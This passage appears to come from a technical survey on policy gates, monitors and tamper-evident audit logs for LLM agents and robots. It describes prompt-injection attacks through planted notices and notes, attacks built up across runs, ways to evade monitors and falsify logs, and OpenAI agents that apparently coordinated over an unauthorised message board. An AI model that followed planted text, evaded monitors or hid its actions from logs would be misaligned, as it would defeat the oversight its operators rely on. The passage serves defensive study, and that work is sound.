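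Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built FORGE, which checks an agent's actions against rules written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. One of their rules is:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

This blocks an action that sends something outside the organisation if the action depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data.

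FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email a stranger. The document is labelled "untrusted" and the file "sensitive". Both labels pass along the links to the email, so FORGE blocks it. If the agent had read only public documents, the same email would go through. A fixed rule that checks only the email's text might not distinguish these cases.

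In FORGE, as in Bhattarai and Vu's design, an action the policy denies will never run, provided that the system checks every action the policy covers before running it. FORGE's guarantee also requires the facts given to the policy to be accurate. If the robot's estimated position is wrong, the policy might approve a movement that would be safe at that position but is unsafe at the robot's actual one.

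Palumbo and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the policy and that it matches what its owner intended. FORGE can use a language model to translate written instructions into Datalog, but the guarantee doesn't cover the translation, which might omit a clause or get a condition wrong. They recommend checking that every relevant instruction has a rule and that every rule comes from an instruction.

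Missing facts are a less obvious problem. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so if nobody has labelled a web page as untrusted, the rule above finds no untrusted input and allows the email. An owner can reverse this default with rules that allow an action only when certain facts are present. For example, "allow a delivery only if the dock comes from the order system" is safer than "refuse a delivery if the dock comes from a sign", because the second rule would miss a false dock number on a web page.

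An agent whose only safeguard was a prompt telling it not to leak data sent top-secret plans to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, no data leaked. On AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks also used to test CaMeL, FORGE cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. An attacker can still succeed through actions that the policy allows, so the remaining attacks don't contradict the guarantee.

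With no attack under way, FORGE sharply reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter policy that tracked information flow, security was similar but the agent completed only 33.2%. An owner who reads only the attack figures would miss this difference.

### Safe actions that nobody authorised

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that has to take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The model changes the plan. The route to Station 103 is clear and the robot keeps to its speed limit, so nothing would trigger a physical safety monitor.

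The AuthGuard-R design adds a gate that checks whether the operator authorised the action. The software turns the operator's request into a structured mission, which lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, the numerical limits and an expiry time. The operator confirms and signs the mission. The gate then compares every proposed action with it.

The gate also tracks where each value came from. Text from the camera may describe the surroundings, but only a newly signed mission can change the destination. A separate safety gate checks for physical hazards, and the robot acts only if both gates accept. AuthGuard-R also keeps a hash-chained audit record of the decisions.

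This design can cause delays. If the notice is right and Station 101 is closed, the robot still has to wait until an operator signs a new mission.

Chepuri and Srivastava wrote 11 unauthorised actions that were physically safe, such as carrying the wrong object or reusing an old mission. The safety gate alone let all 11 through, while the two gates together blocked all of them and accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test. Because the 11 actions were chosen to pass the safety gate, the test shows that the gate can miss unauthorised actions, but not how often this would matter.

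The next tests are more informative because real models proposed the actions. In 240 trials, planted text tried to change the mission.

| Model proposing the actions | Attack | Proposals that broke the mission | Rejected by AuthGuard-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed wording | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wording revised after each reply | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed wording | 50 of 60 | 50 |
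| Qwen2.5 7B | Wording revised after each reply | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The gate rejected all 109 proposals that broke the mission. The two models differed greatly in how often they followed the planted text, but the gate kept both within the signed mission.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 109 proposals came from repeated trials of only six types of attack. Seven legitimate actions are too few to measure false refusals, since a gate that wrongly refused a third of such actions would still have about a 6% chance of accepting all seven. The tests used symbolic actions, without a robot or a physical simulator.

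### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden one

Suppose one warehouse robot takes a locked medicine case to a dock, and another takes the key there. If each delivery is permitted on its own, a gate that checks one robot at a time will allow both, even though they put the case and its key in the same place.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) simulates this problem with three drones and a ground vehicle on a surveillance mission. The vehicles' orders forbade them to assemble a complete profile of a protected facility. A planted note instructed the language models planning the mission to divide the work. One vehicle recorded the facility's coordinates, a second took pictures, a third gathered information on its communications, and the fourth mapped its access routes.

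Each vehicle stayed within its own limits, but together they broke three mission rules: they completed the forbidden profile, exceeded the group's limit on radio transmissions, and entered a sensitive zone without authorisation from command. Monitors on the individual vehicles detected none of these violations, while a monitor that combined their reports detected all three and identified the vehicles responsible.

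The combined monitor depends on reports arriving, so Kekatos and colleagues also tested it with one report missing and with one vehicle jammed. They compared a version on an ordinary network with a version that tracks missing evidence. The second version numbers the reports, so a gap in the numbers shows that a report is lost. Its clock runs separately from the vehicles, so it can also detect when a vehicle has gone silent.

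| Monitoring | No fault | One report lost | One vehicle jammed | Violations wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle separately | 0 of 3 detected | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Combined, ordinary network | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Combined, tracking missing evidence | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, and 1 "unknown" | 1 of 3, and 2 "unknown" | 0 |

Tracking missing evidence changed the monitor's answer from "no violation" to "unknown", though it didn't recover the lost information. This is an improvement because a commander can respond to "unknown" by holding the mission or sending another vehicle to look. In the warehouse, the owner would have to decide beforehand what the robots do while the answer is "unknown".

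These were controlled simulations with known answers, and Kekatos and colleagues caution against reading the scores as accuracy in the field. The monitor also detects only combinations that someone has thought to forbid. It combines events only within a single mission, so an attacker could avoid it by spreading the collection over several missions.

Sterling's two agents that overspend a shared budget have the same problem, which database researchers call write skew. A single decision point can block the second purchase only if it has a record of the first.

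Many gates start afresh with every run. According to Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, this lets an attacker build up harm across runs, for example by leaving fragments in the agent's memory until they form a working attack. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an attack succeeds. If failures are independent, a defence that stops 95% of attacks in each run will probably fail at least once in 14 runs.

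A gate can carry a risk score from one run to the next, but if the score fades, an attacker can wait until it is low enough. Suppose a suspicious run raises the score to 0.8, the gate refuses risky actions while the score is above 0.5, and the score falls by 10% after every quiet run. After five quiet runs the score is about 0.47, and the gate allows risky actions again. Wu and colleagues therefore stop the score from fading once the agent has broken a definite rule, for example by making an unauthorised change to its stored memory. A high score based only on a model's suspicion still fades, so one mistaken judgement doesn't restrict the agent for the rest of the session.

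Attacks across runs succeeded 0.1% of the time against the system, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% against the other defences tested. The attacks targeted information that persists between runs, so defences that start afresh each run were likely to do badly. The agent still completed 96.9% of the target tasks when there was no attack.

### Wrong and outdated rules

AuthGuard-R had a faulty rule at first. Chepuri and Srivastava meant to let the robot return to its base only when its battery was low, but they left the battery condition out of the policy. When a model proposed an unnecessary return, the gate correctly applied the policy as written and allowed it. After they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate refused it.

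They found the omission because they knew what the robot should have done. In a warehouse, the log would show a permitted trip, and perhaps nobody would ask about it. Owners can look for such omissions by listing actions the gate should refuse and testing the gate on them before the robot starts work.

Rules that suit one setting can also be inadequate for another. Yang measured how many dangerous actions the 174 rules missed in three sets of test cases. They missed 6.2% in the set that developers had used to tune them and 6.1% in a second set, but 46 of 87 (52.9%) in an outside set about cloud accounts, software build systems and similar subjects.

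The two low miss rates make the rules look more effective than they are. When a case in the second set exposed a missing rule, the developers added the rule and kept the case in the set. The high miss rate partly reflects gaps in coverage, because nobody had designed the default rules for those subjects. But even without an attacker, a change of subject was enough to make the rules miss more than half of the dangerous actions.

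A robot's owner could cause the same drop by adding an arm. Rules about routes and speeds would not cover lifting or gripping, and the gate might allow every proposal for the arm because none matched a forbidden pattern. The team should therefore test a gate on cases that nobody used to write its rules, and write new cases whenever the robot gets a new tool.

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm prevents harm only if

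time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm

Kekatos and colleagues' monitor reports the forbidden profile as soon as the last piece of evidence arrives. It processes evidence quickly, and a report typically takes 3.7 milliseconds to cross the network, or 42 milliseconds on a poor link. But by then the last vehicle has already collected its part. The owner would need a gate that blocks the final collection, or at least blocks the finished profile from being sent to anyone.

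Detecting silence takes much longer, because the monitor has to wait before it can distinguish a jammed vehicle from a slow connection. With a timeout of 2 seconds, it wrongly reported silence about 2.9 times per mission. With 5 seconds, it did so about once every two missions and detected jamming after roughly 4 seconds, which can be shorter than the timeout because the last message may arrive before the jamming starts. With 10 seconds, it made no false reports but took about 9 seconds to detect jamming.

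Those delays may be acceptable for a surveillance mission, but they are too long for a moving ground robot, which needs an onboard rule for what to do when it cannot reach the monitor.

Wu and colleagues' system also makes some of its checks after the agent's tools have run. Their guarantee puts a fixed ceiling on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions, however long the agent runs, but that ceiling is above zero. An owner might accept a few wrong €10 payments before the system halts, but not a few collisions.

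Responding to a problem often takes longer than detecting it. Suppose a robot is taking a crate to an unwatched dock, a three-minute trip, and a monitor detects this within a second. If the supervisor doesn't check the alarm for ten minutes, the crate will be gone. The robot should therefore stop as soon as the alarm goes off and wait for the supervisor to decide whether it may continue.

### Do two gates miss the same actions?

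Owners often add a second gate in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. If gate 1 misses a fraction p₁ of dangerous actions and gate 2 misses p₂, the fraction that both miss is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The coefficient φ measures how closely the two gates' misses are correlated. It is 0 when the misses are uncorrelated and 1 when both gates miss the same actions. If each gate misses 10% of dangerous actions, both miss 1% at φ = 0 and 3.7%, almost four times as many, at a moderate correlation of φ = 0.3.

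In a study published in October 2026, Yang measured φ for the 174 rules and four model-based judges. The test had 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. The gates could also return "review", which sends the action to a person, so Yang calculated the results twice.

| Pair of gates | Median φ if "review" counts as a miss | Median φ if "review" counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
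| Rules and a judge | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Two judges | 0.430 | 0.342 |

For example, two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions, counting "review" as a catch. If their misses had been unrelated, both judges would have missed the same action in about 1.1% of cases. Both missed it in 5.2%, or 29 cases. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, and the rules and one of these judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from unrelated misses.

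Using a second judge from a different company didn't help much. A DeepSeek judge's misses correlated at 0.40 to 0.50 with those of the other four judges when "review" counted as a miss. Some actions may be hard for any language model to judge. Yang estimated that this shared difficulty explains between 31.8% and 61.8% of the overlap between judges, depending on the measure, so the cause remains unclear.

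The result for rules and judges is promising but less certain. Yang states that "independence was not established", because the data were too limited to rule out a meaningful correlation. The rules and the judges overlapped considerably more on another research team's set of risky commands, where every gate missed most cases. The study also had no attacker who adapted to the gates, and such an attacker could look for an action that gets past both.

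A low correlation between misses doesn't make a gate good, either. On the outside set, the rules missed over half of the dangerous actions, so even if their misses were unrelated to a judge's, they would let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge missed.

Improving one gate may not reduce what two gates miss together. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which cut the rules' miss rate for dangerous actions from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules caught only actions that every group of three judges also caught. A team should therefore run the same cases through all its gates and count the actions that none of them stops.

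For the robot, this is a reason to pair a judge with a rule about destinations rather than with another judge. The evidence is indirect, because Yang tested text rules on computer commands and did not test physical monitors.

### A thousand alarms for ten harmful actions

More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a week, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones.

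- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Of about 1,000 alarms, 9 or 10 are real and the rest are false. The monitor is quite accurate, but harmful actions are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless actions produces far more false alarms than real ones.

If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the company needs about 34 hours of review a week. A person who has dismissed a hundred false alarms since the last real one is likely to start dismissing them without checking them, which is the rubber-stamping that Tallam warns about. If the reviewer then overlooks two real cases, they have missed more harmful actions than the monitor, which misses one every two weeks on average.

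A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic for a model-based judge. In Yang's tests, the Claude judges raised false alarms on between 4 and 76 of 379 harmless actions (roughly 1% to 20%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest count, although an older set of results recorded as coming from the same version had only six. Some of the harmless actions were deliberately difficult, so routine work might trigger fewer alarms, but an owner should measure the rate on their own system.

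A gate's miss rate also depends on how well people review the actions it refers to them. One judge in Yang's study answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person stops all of those and 9.8% if a person stops none. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study can't show which figure is more realistic. A reviewer who gets 1,000 alarms a week may let some dangerous actions through, so the lower figure isn't a safe assumption for a company with that workload.

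Better detection barely reduces this load. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% finds an extra 0.4 harmful actions a week but does not remove any false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 110 alarms, of which roughly one in twelve would be real.

Another option is to call a person only when two monitors both raise an alarm. If both performed like the one above and their errors were unrelated, false alarms would fall from 1,000 to about 10 a week, and the pair would still catch about 9 of the 10 harmful actions. But the correlation formula applies to false alarms too, so at φ = 0.3 there would be about 307 a week. Requiring both alarms also means an attacker has to fool only one monitor.

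Many decisions don't need a person. If a proposed dock doesn't match the order, the gate can refuse it automatically, and a wrong refusal does little more than delay the delivery. Palumbo and colleagues' system returns the reason for a refusal to the agent, which can then try something else. With the system in place, the average success rate on a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, so automatic refusals don't always reduce task success.

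Automatic refusals give a persistent model more chances to search for gaps, as OpenAI's agents did. The gate could allow one or two corrected proposals, then stop the task and alert a person. That person would get fewer alarms, each with a list of what the model had already tried.

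## Append-only logs: what they prove and what they miss

Investigators of a collision or a missing crate have to work largely from the log. They need to know that nobody has changed its entries (integrity) and that it contains everything relevant (completeness). A hash chain, the usual technical protection for a log, helps with integrity but not completeness.

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry covers both that entry and the previous hash:

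h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the robot's log has three entries, and after a collision someone changes the second to blame a different operator. The hashes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Original hash | Recomputed after the text of entry 2 changes | Recomputed after its stored hash changes too |
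|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model proposes a route through aisle 6 | 7c1f | 7c1f | 7c1f |
| 2. Operator A approves the route | b20a | 91d3, which doesn't match | 91d3, which now matches |
| 3. Robot enters aisle 6 | 4e96 | 4e96 | 0f58, which doesn't match |

Changing only the text of entry 2 causes a mismatch at that entry. If the editor also replaces the entry's stored hash, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because entry 3's hash depends on entry 2's hash.

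But someone who controls the whole log can continue to the end, replacing 4e96 with 0f58 and recomputing any later hashes. The result is a valid chain that names the wrong operator. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) therefore describes a hash chain alone as detecting only local edits. The same person could also delete entry 3, since the first two entries form a valid chain without it.

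A secret key makes rebuilding harder. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) used a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the key, and tried five kinds of tampering 100 times each. The check detected all 500 attempts, but this result assumes the attacker doesn't have the key. The software that writes the robot's log needs the key, so an administrator of the edge server could probably get it. The tests also didn't include removing entries from the end of the log.

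### What a checkpoint adds

A checkpoint is a signed summary of the log at one moment, held by a party that doesn't write the log. It can be as small as the latest hash, the number of entries and the time. If the robot's insurer holds a checkpoint showing that entry 3 has the hash 4e96, neither the rebuilt chain nor the shortened one will match it.

Entries written since the last checkpoint are still exposed. If the orchestrator sends 2 commands a second, logs each one, and sends a checkpoint once a minute, an attacker who takes over the server just before a checkpoint can rewrite or delete up to

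2 × 60 = 120 entries.

A checkpoint every ten seconds would reduce this to 20. Sending every entry to another company, as in the robot's matrix, leaves only the entries still in transit. A full copy can also restore deleted entries, which a checkpoint can't, but a checkpoint reveals almost nothing about the deliveries.

Somebody has to notice when checkpoints stop arriving, because an operator with something to hide could delay them and an attacker could block them. That risk is another reason to limit how long the robot may run without its log server.

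### Edit, delete, reorder, and show two histories

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined chains and checkpoints in a logging system for agents and tested it against four attacks: editing an entry, deleting entries, reordering entries, and showing different histories to different readers. In the last attack, a robot's owner might give the insurer a log in which the operator approved a route and give the manufacturer one in which the gate approved it automatically. Each log is a valid chain, so neither reader can detect the discrepancy alone.

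The recorder chains its entries and groups them into batches. It combines the hashes in each batch in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left, called the Merkle root. With 100 entries in a batch, a reader can verify that one of them belongs there using about seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 entries. The recorder then links the batches:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

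M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, and R_t is the checkpoint published to a public blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next link no longer matches.

The test tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic entries at ten positions, including the last two.

| Operation | Detected by the chain alone | With Merkle batches | With published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
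| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed edits and deletions at one position, the final entry, because no later hash depended on it.

The perfect scores come from only ten positions for each operation. The results for the chain and the batches also seem to hold only if the attacker leaves the other hashes unchanged. An attacker who controlled the host could presumably rebuild the batches too, and then only the published checkpoints would expose the change.

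Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Parties who agree on an auditor in advance may do better with a timestamping service or a public transparency log than with a blockchain. A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to trust. A warehouse owner, insurer and manufacturer can usually agree on an auditor in their contract, so the simpler options are probably enough for the robot.

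### After the attacker takes over the host

Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt a limit from Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Once an attacker fully controls the machine that writes the log, nobody can trust the new entries, and the system can protect only the entries written earlier.

Suppose the edge server sends a checkpoint at 10:00:00 and an attacker takes control of the server at 10:00:20. Any change to entries written before the checkpoint can be detected. The server wrote 40 genuine entries in the next 20 seconds, but the attacker can alter them without detection.

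Any entry written after 10:00:20 may have been false when it was written. The checkpoint at 10:01:00 will cover false entries too, and will prove only that nobody has changed them since. An investigator therefore has to work out when the takeover happened, preferably from evidence outside the compromised server.

### A claim about emails, in five states of evidence

An untampered chain can also lack entries. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes integrity from completeness using a hypothetical firm whose agent emails documents and which claims that "a person approves every external email".

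In that form nobody can check the claim, because it doesn't identify a policy, a period or any records. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period covered
- the records required, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The rewritten claim is that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person had first approved a grant (a recorded permission) naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. The evidence comes from the agent's own log, the authorisation server's record of grants, and the mail gateway's record of deliveries.

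The evidence supports the claim if it covers every relevant email and each one complied with the policy. It contradicts the claim if any email definitely broke the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record what the agent sent |
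| B | All three records agree about one email, approved at 10:02:11 and delivered at 10:02:15 | This email complied, but the claim needs the same evidence for all the others |
| C | Someone confirmed an email to a press address in the agent's chat window, but the complete grant log has no matching grant | Contradicted |
| D | The agent's entry for an email lacks the identifier that would link it to a grant, and a storage migration lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
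| E | The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes its check and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The valid chain doesn't show which of these happened.

Zhao proves a more general point by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so any rule based only on the log must produce the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

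A checkpoint can't reveal an email that never entered the log, because it covers only the log's entries, which are the same whether or not the email existed. Nobody has to tamper with the log to hide the email.

A claim is therefore much easier to contradict than to support. One email without a grant contradicts it if the grant log is complete, but supporting it requires an independent record that would have shown any violation. For the robot, the medicine store's door controller could provide that record if the robot's edge server can't write to it. If the door opened for the robot 41 times in March and the robot's log lists 40 visits, someone needs to explain the difference.

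This proof assumes that the agent's side may leave out actions but never invents them. Dropping that assumption wouldn't make a claim any easier to support, but it would slightly weaken the contradiction in state C, because the agent's own entry is part of the evidence that the agent sent the email.

### The 28-case experiment

A valid hash chain doesn't make a log complete. To show this, Zhao cites *Hearsay*, a preprint in which Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to the log kept by aider's harness, the software that runs the agent, and made the harness falsify the log as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, such as a report that the tests had passed. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged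 all of them.

The outside log, called a ledger, came from a separate process that the harness couldn't control. It recorded every request to the model, every reply, every program that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the ledger with aider's record, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in aider's record as a fabrication.

The chain's failure was predictable because the harness computed its hashes over whatever it wrote, so they matched whether the text was true or false. The outside ledger's perfect score came from the easiest of several tests. That test was the easiest because Dai and colleagues already knew what was false in each record.

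In a harder test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before producing any records, then altered 66 of the records. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test with five record formats, it detected 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is less certain. It flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions named in advance, and one after the researchers had read the records and added more exceptions.

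The ledger also exposed a real fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, this and one other kind of rejection left gaps in 19 of the harness's 28 records.

Reading one record carefully is a poor substitute for having a second record to compare it with. In a separate test on records altered with some care, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, while a human panel identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

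A harness could also send the model false information, which would then enter any record of the model's traffic. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing failed test results into passes before the model saw them. The ledger's record of the model's messages contained the false results, but its record of running programs contained the true exit codes, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A compromised edge server could similarly send a robot's model a false report that a blocked aisle is clear. To detect this, an owner would need the robot's own sensor record as well as a copy of the model's messages.

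The operator must also be unable to rewrite the second record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly. Where the provider keeps no such copies, an operator who controls the harness and the ledger could change both. Their tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so nobody yet knows how well the comparison would work on a robot that runs all day.

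None of the 16 audited agent frameworks keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but each framework writes its own.

### Entries lost by accident

A log can be incomplete by accident. When Jing had several programs write to the same append-only ledger at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Twelve entries were also garbled, and the program that read the ledger skipped garbled lines without warning. The robot could have the same problem if its orchestrator, gate and monitor all write to one file.

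Making the writers take turns and confirm each write reduced the losses to zero, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing also recommends a regular health check that counts unreadable lines.

### What the entries leave out

A log that records every action is still of limited use if its entries lack important details. Zhao reports that a September 2026 draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, including the requested action but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A robot's log written to the same minimum could record a delivery without identifying the dock.

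The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues records eight things about each action: what the model proposed, what the gate decided, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent had used, which code versions were running, and who delegated the task. Storing these in separate fields makes the log easier to search. In a simulated prompt-injection incident, a keyword search of a plain log for the gate's decisions returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only that entry.

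*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes software that logs each movement of information between an agent's prompt, history, memory and surroundings, as well as the agent's actions. Shah and Kathrotia tested it on 120 simulated runs with deliberate faults, such as a memory that had lost its source or an approval used a second time. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the faults, and the full records exposed 98.3%. They chose faults that occur in these movements, so a log of tool calls was bound to miss many of them, and the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

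Links between entries were especially useful for tracing faults. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields that connect each piece of text to its source, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Chepuri and Srivastava include such fields in their hospital robot's audit records, so an investigator can see that an attempt to change the destination came from camera text rather than an operator.

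### Confirmations that aren't authorisations

In state C of the email case, the log contained a confirmation, and someone may have clicked "yes". But the agent's interface wrote that entry, and the policy required a grant from a separate server. The agent's software could have shown the person a different recipient, or logged a click that never happened.

For the robot, an entry that reads "shift manager approved" is equally weak if the software that asked for approval also wrote the entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend storing a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the exact action. This would show that someone with the manager's key approved dock 9, but not whether the manager had read the request or understood why the dock had changed.

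### Events at the model provider

The owner's log ends where the provider's systems begin, so it misses any lookup that the model makes from there.

The provider's hardware can also retain information that the owner thinks is gone. To save time, a server may keep its intermediate calculations from earlier text. If an agent abandons a line of work and deletes the text from its prompt, those calculations can still influence its next answer. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of openly available models in which these leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The new requests did not contain the deleted text, so an investigator reading them would not find the cause.

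An owner who runs the model on their own server can record which stored calculations each answer used. Commercial providers may hide this, so Shah and Kathrotia suggest marking the state as unknown and, after undoing any work, resending the whole prompt without reusing the stored calculations.

### Keeping evidence without exposing everyone

A log detailed enough to explain an incident also records what staff do all day. To limit this exposure, Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the details and store them apart from the chain. Each entry has its own decryption key, so an auditor investigating three deliveries can receive three keys and learn nothing about the other entries in the batch.

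The separation depends on cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every entry in it. Deleting someone's data requires destroying or replacing that batch key as well, since anyone who has it can recreate the individual keys. The chain stays valid after such a deletion, but Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that the deletion satisfies European privacy law.

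Hashes can leak information too. If a warehouse has twelve docks, anyone can hash all twelve names and see which one matches an entry. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for identifiers, which prevent this as long as the key stays secret.

### Reading the log after the harm

Even a perfect record of the delivery to dock 9 doesn't undo it. In the email case, Zhao recommends that the gateway check for a grant before delivering each email, so that the evidence an auditor would need later can also be used to prevent the harm.

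The same approach would work for the robot. If the medicine store's door controller checks for the pharmacist's approval before opening the door, it blocks unapproved access and leaves an independent record. Where that isn't possible, someone has to compare the records often enough to act on what they find. A nightly comparison could reveal a planted note in the robot's memory before it misdirects another week of deliveries.

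### Time, storage and fees

Keeping a tamper-evident log is cheap compared with the other controls. The table gives measured costs per entry.

| Log | Median time | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log in the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Their full system | 47.6 microseconds | 512 bytes |
| Records by Shah and Kathrotia | 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of record | 524 bytes on average |

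In the full system, the slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds or more, because closing a batch involves signing a checkpoint. Two 512-byte entries a second add up to about 88 megabytes a day. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots for a thousand steps need hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with half a megabyte for the text records. A robot with cameras therefore has to select which frames to keep.

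Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing 1,000 checkpoints on a blockchain costs $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and about $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one checkpoint a minute, the robot's owner would pay roughly $9,900 a day on the main network or $3.30 on the other. These costs depend on fees and the currency's price, so they could change quickly.

Keeping a second record roughly doubles storage at a minimum. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the outside ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, but took 2.78 times as much in practice because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step.

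Searching a long log also takes time. At 50,000 entries, which the robot would reach in about seven hours, finding the oldest entry in Jing's ledger took 676 milliseconds. Reading backwards from the end cut the time for a recent entry from about 164 milliseconds to under one, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. If the gate consults the log before each decision, an attacker could slow it down by asking about very old approvals.

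### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Under a July 2026 amendment, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. Whether a warehouse robot or an invoice agent counts as high-risk depends on the product and its use.

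Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the article doesn't prescribe hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. Zhao objects to relying on it because it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A log could therefore meet the basic recording requirement and still leave state E undecidable. International and European standards on logging were close to completion in September 2026 and may add detail.

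An owner who has to build a log anyway could include outside checkpoints and one independent record from the start, since both are harder to add after a dispute.

### What a log offers against each actor

A log is most useful against insiders who can't write to it, such as a picker or an operator. Knowing that it records their requests may deter them, and they can't remove the entries later. Checkpoints protect only the older entries from an administrator of the edge server, so separation of duties is also needed, with someone else controlling the checkpoints and the independent record. Otherwise the administrator can turn off logging, do the damage and turn logging back on, leaving a valid chain with a gap that nobody has reason to suspect.

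People who plant content usually have no access to the log. A log that records sources can help trace a wrong delivery, as with the dock 9 note, but it can't prevent the first one. If the planted text takes control of the agent, the agent may also act through an unlogged channel, a gap that Shah and Kathrotia leave open.

A network adversary can make the edge server's log misleading without changing its entries. The server records the command it sent, which may not be the command that reached the robot. A second log on the robot would show the difference, and the counters on signed commands would show which ones never arrived. But a missing command looks the same whether someone jammed the link or the signal was weak, so a log is poor evidence of an attack.

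If the model makes a mistake, the entries are probably accurate, so a team can count how often it proposes a blocked route and compare the rate before and after an update. The team may not find out why the model made the mistake, because the model's written explanation is only more output. A model that overreaches is harder to audit. OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and a log that covered only the approved channels would have missed those conversations.
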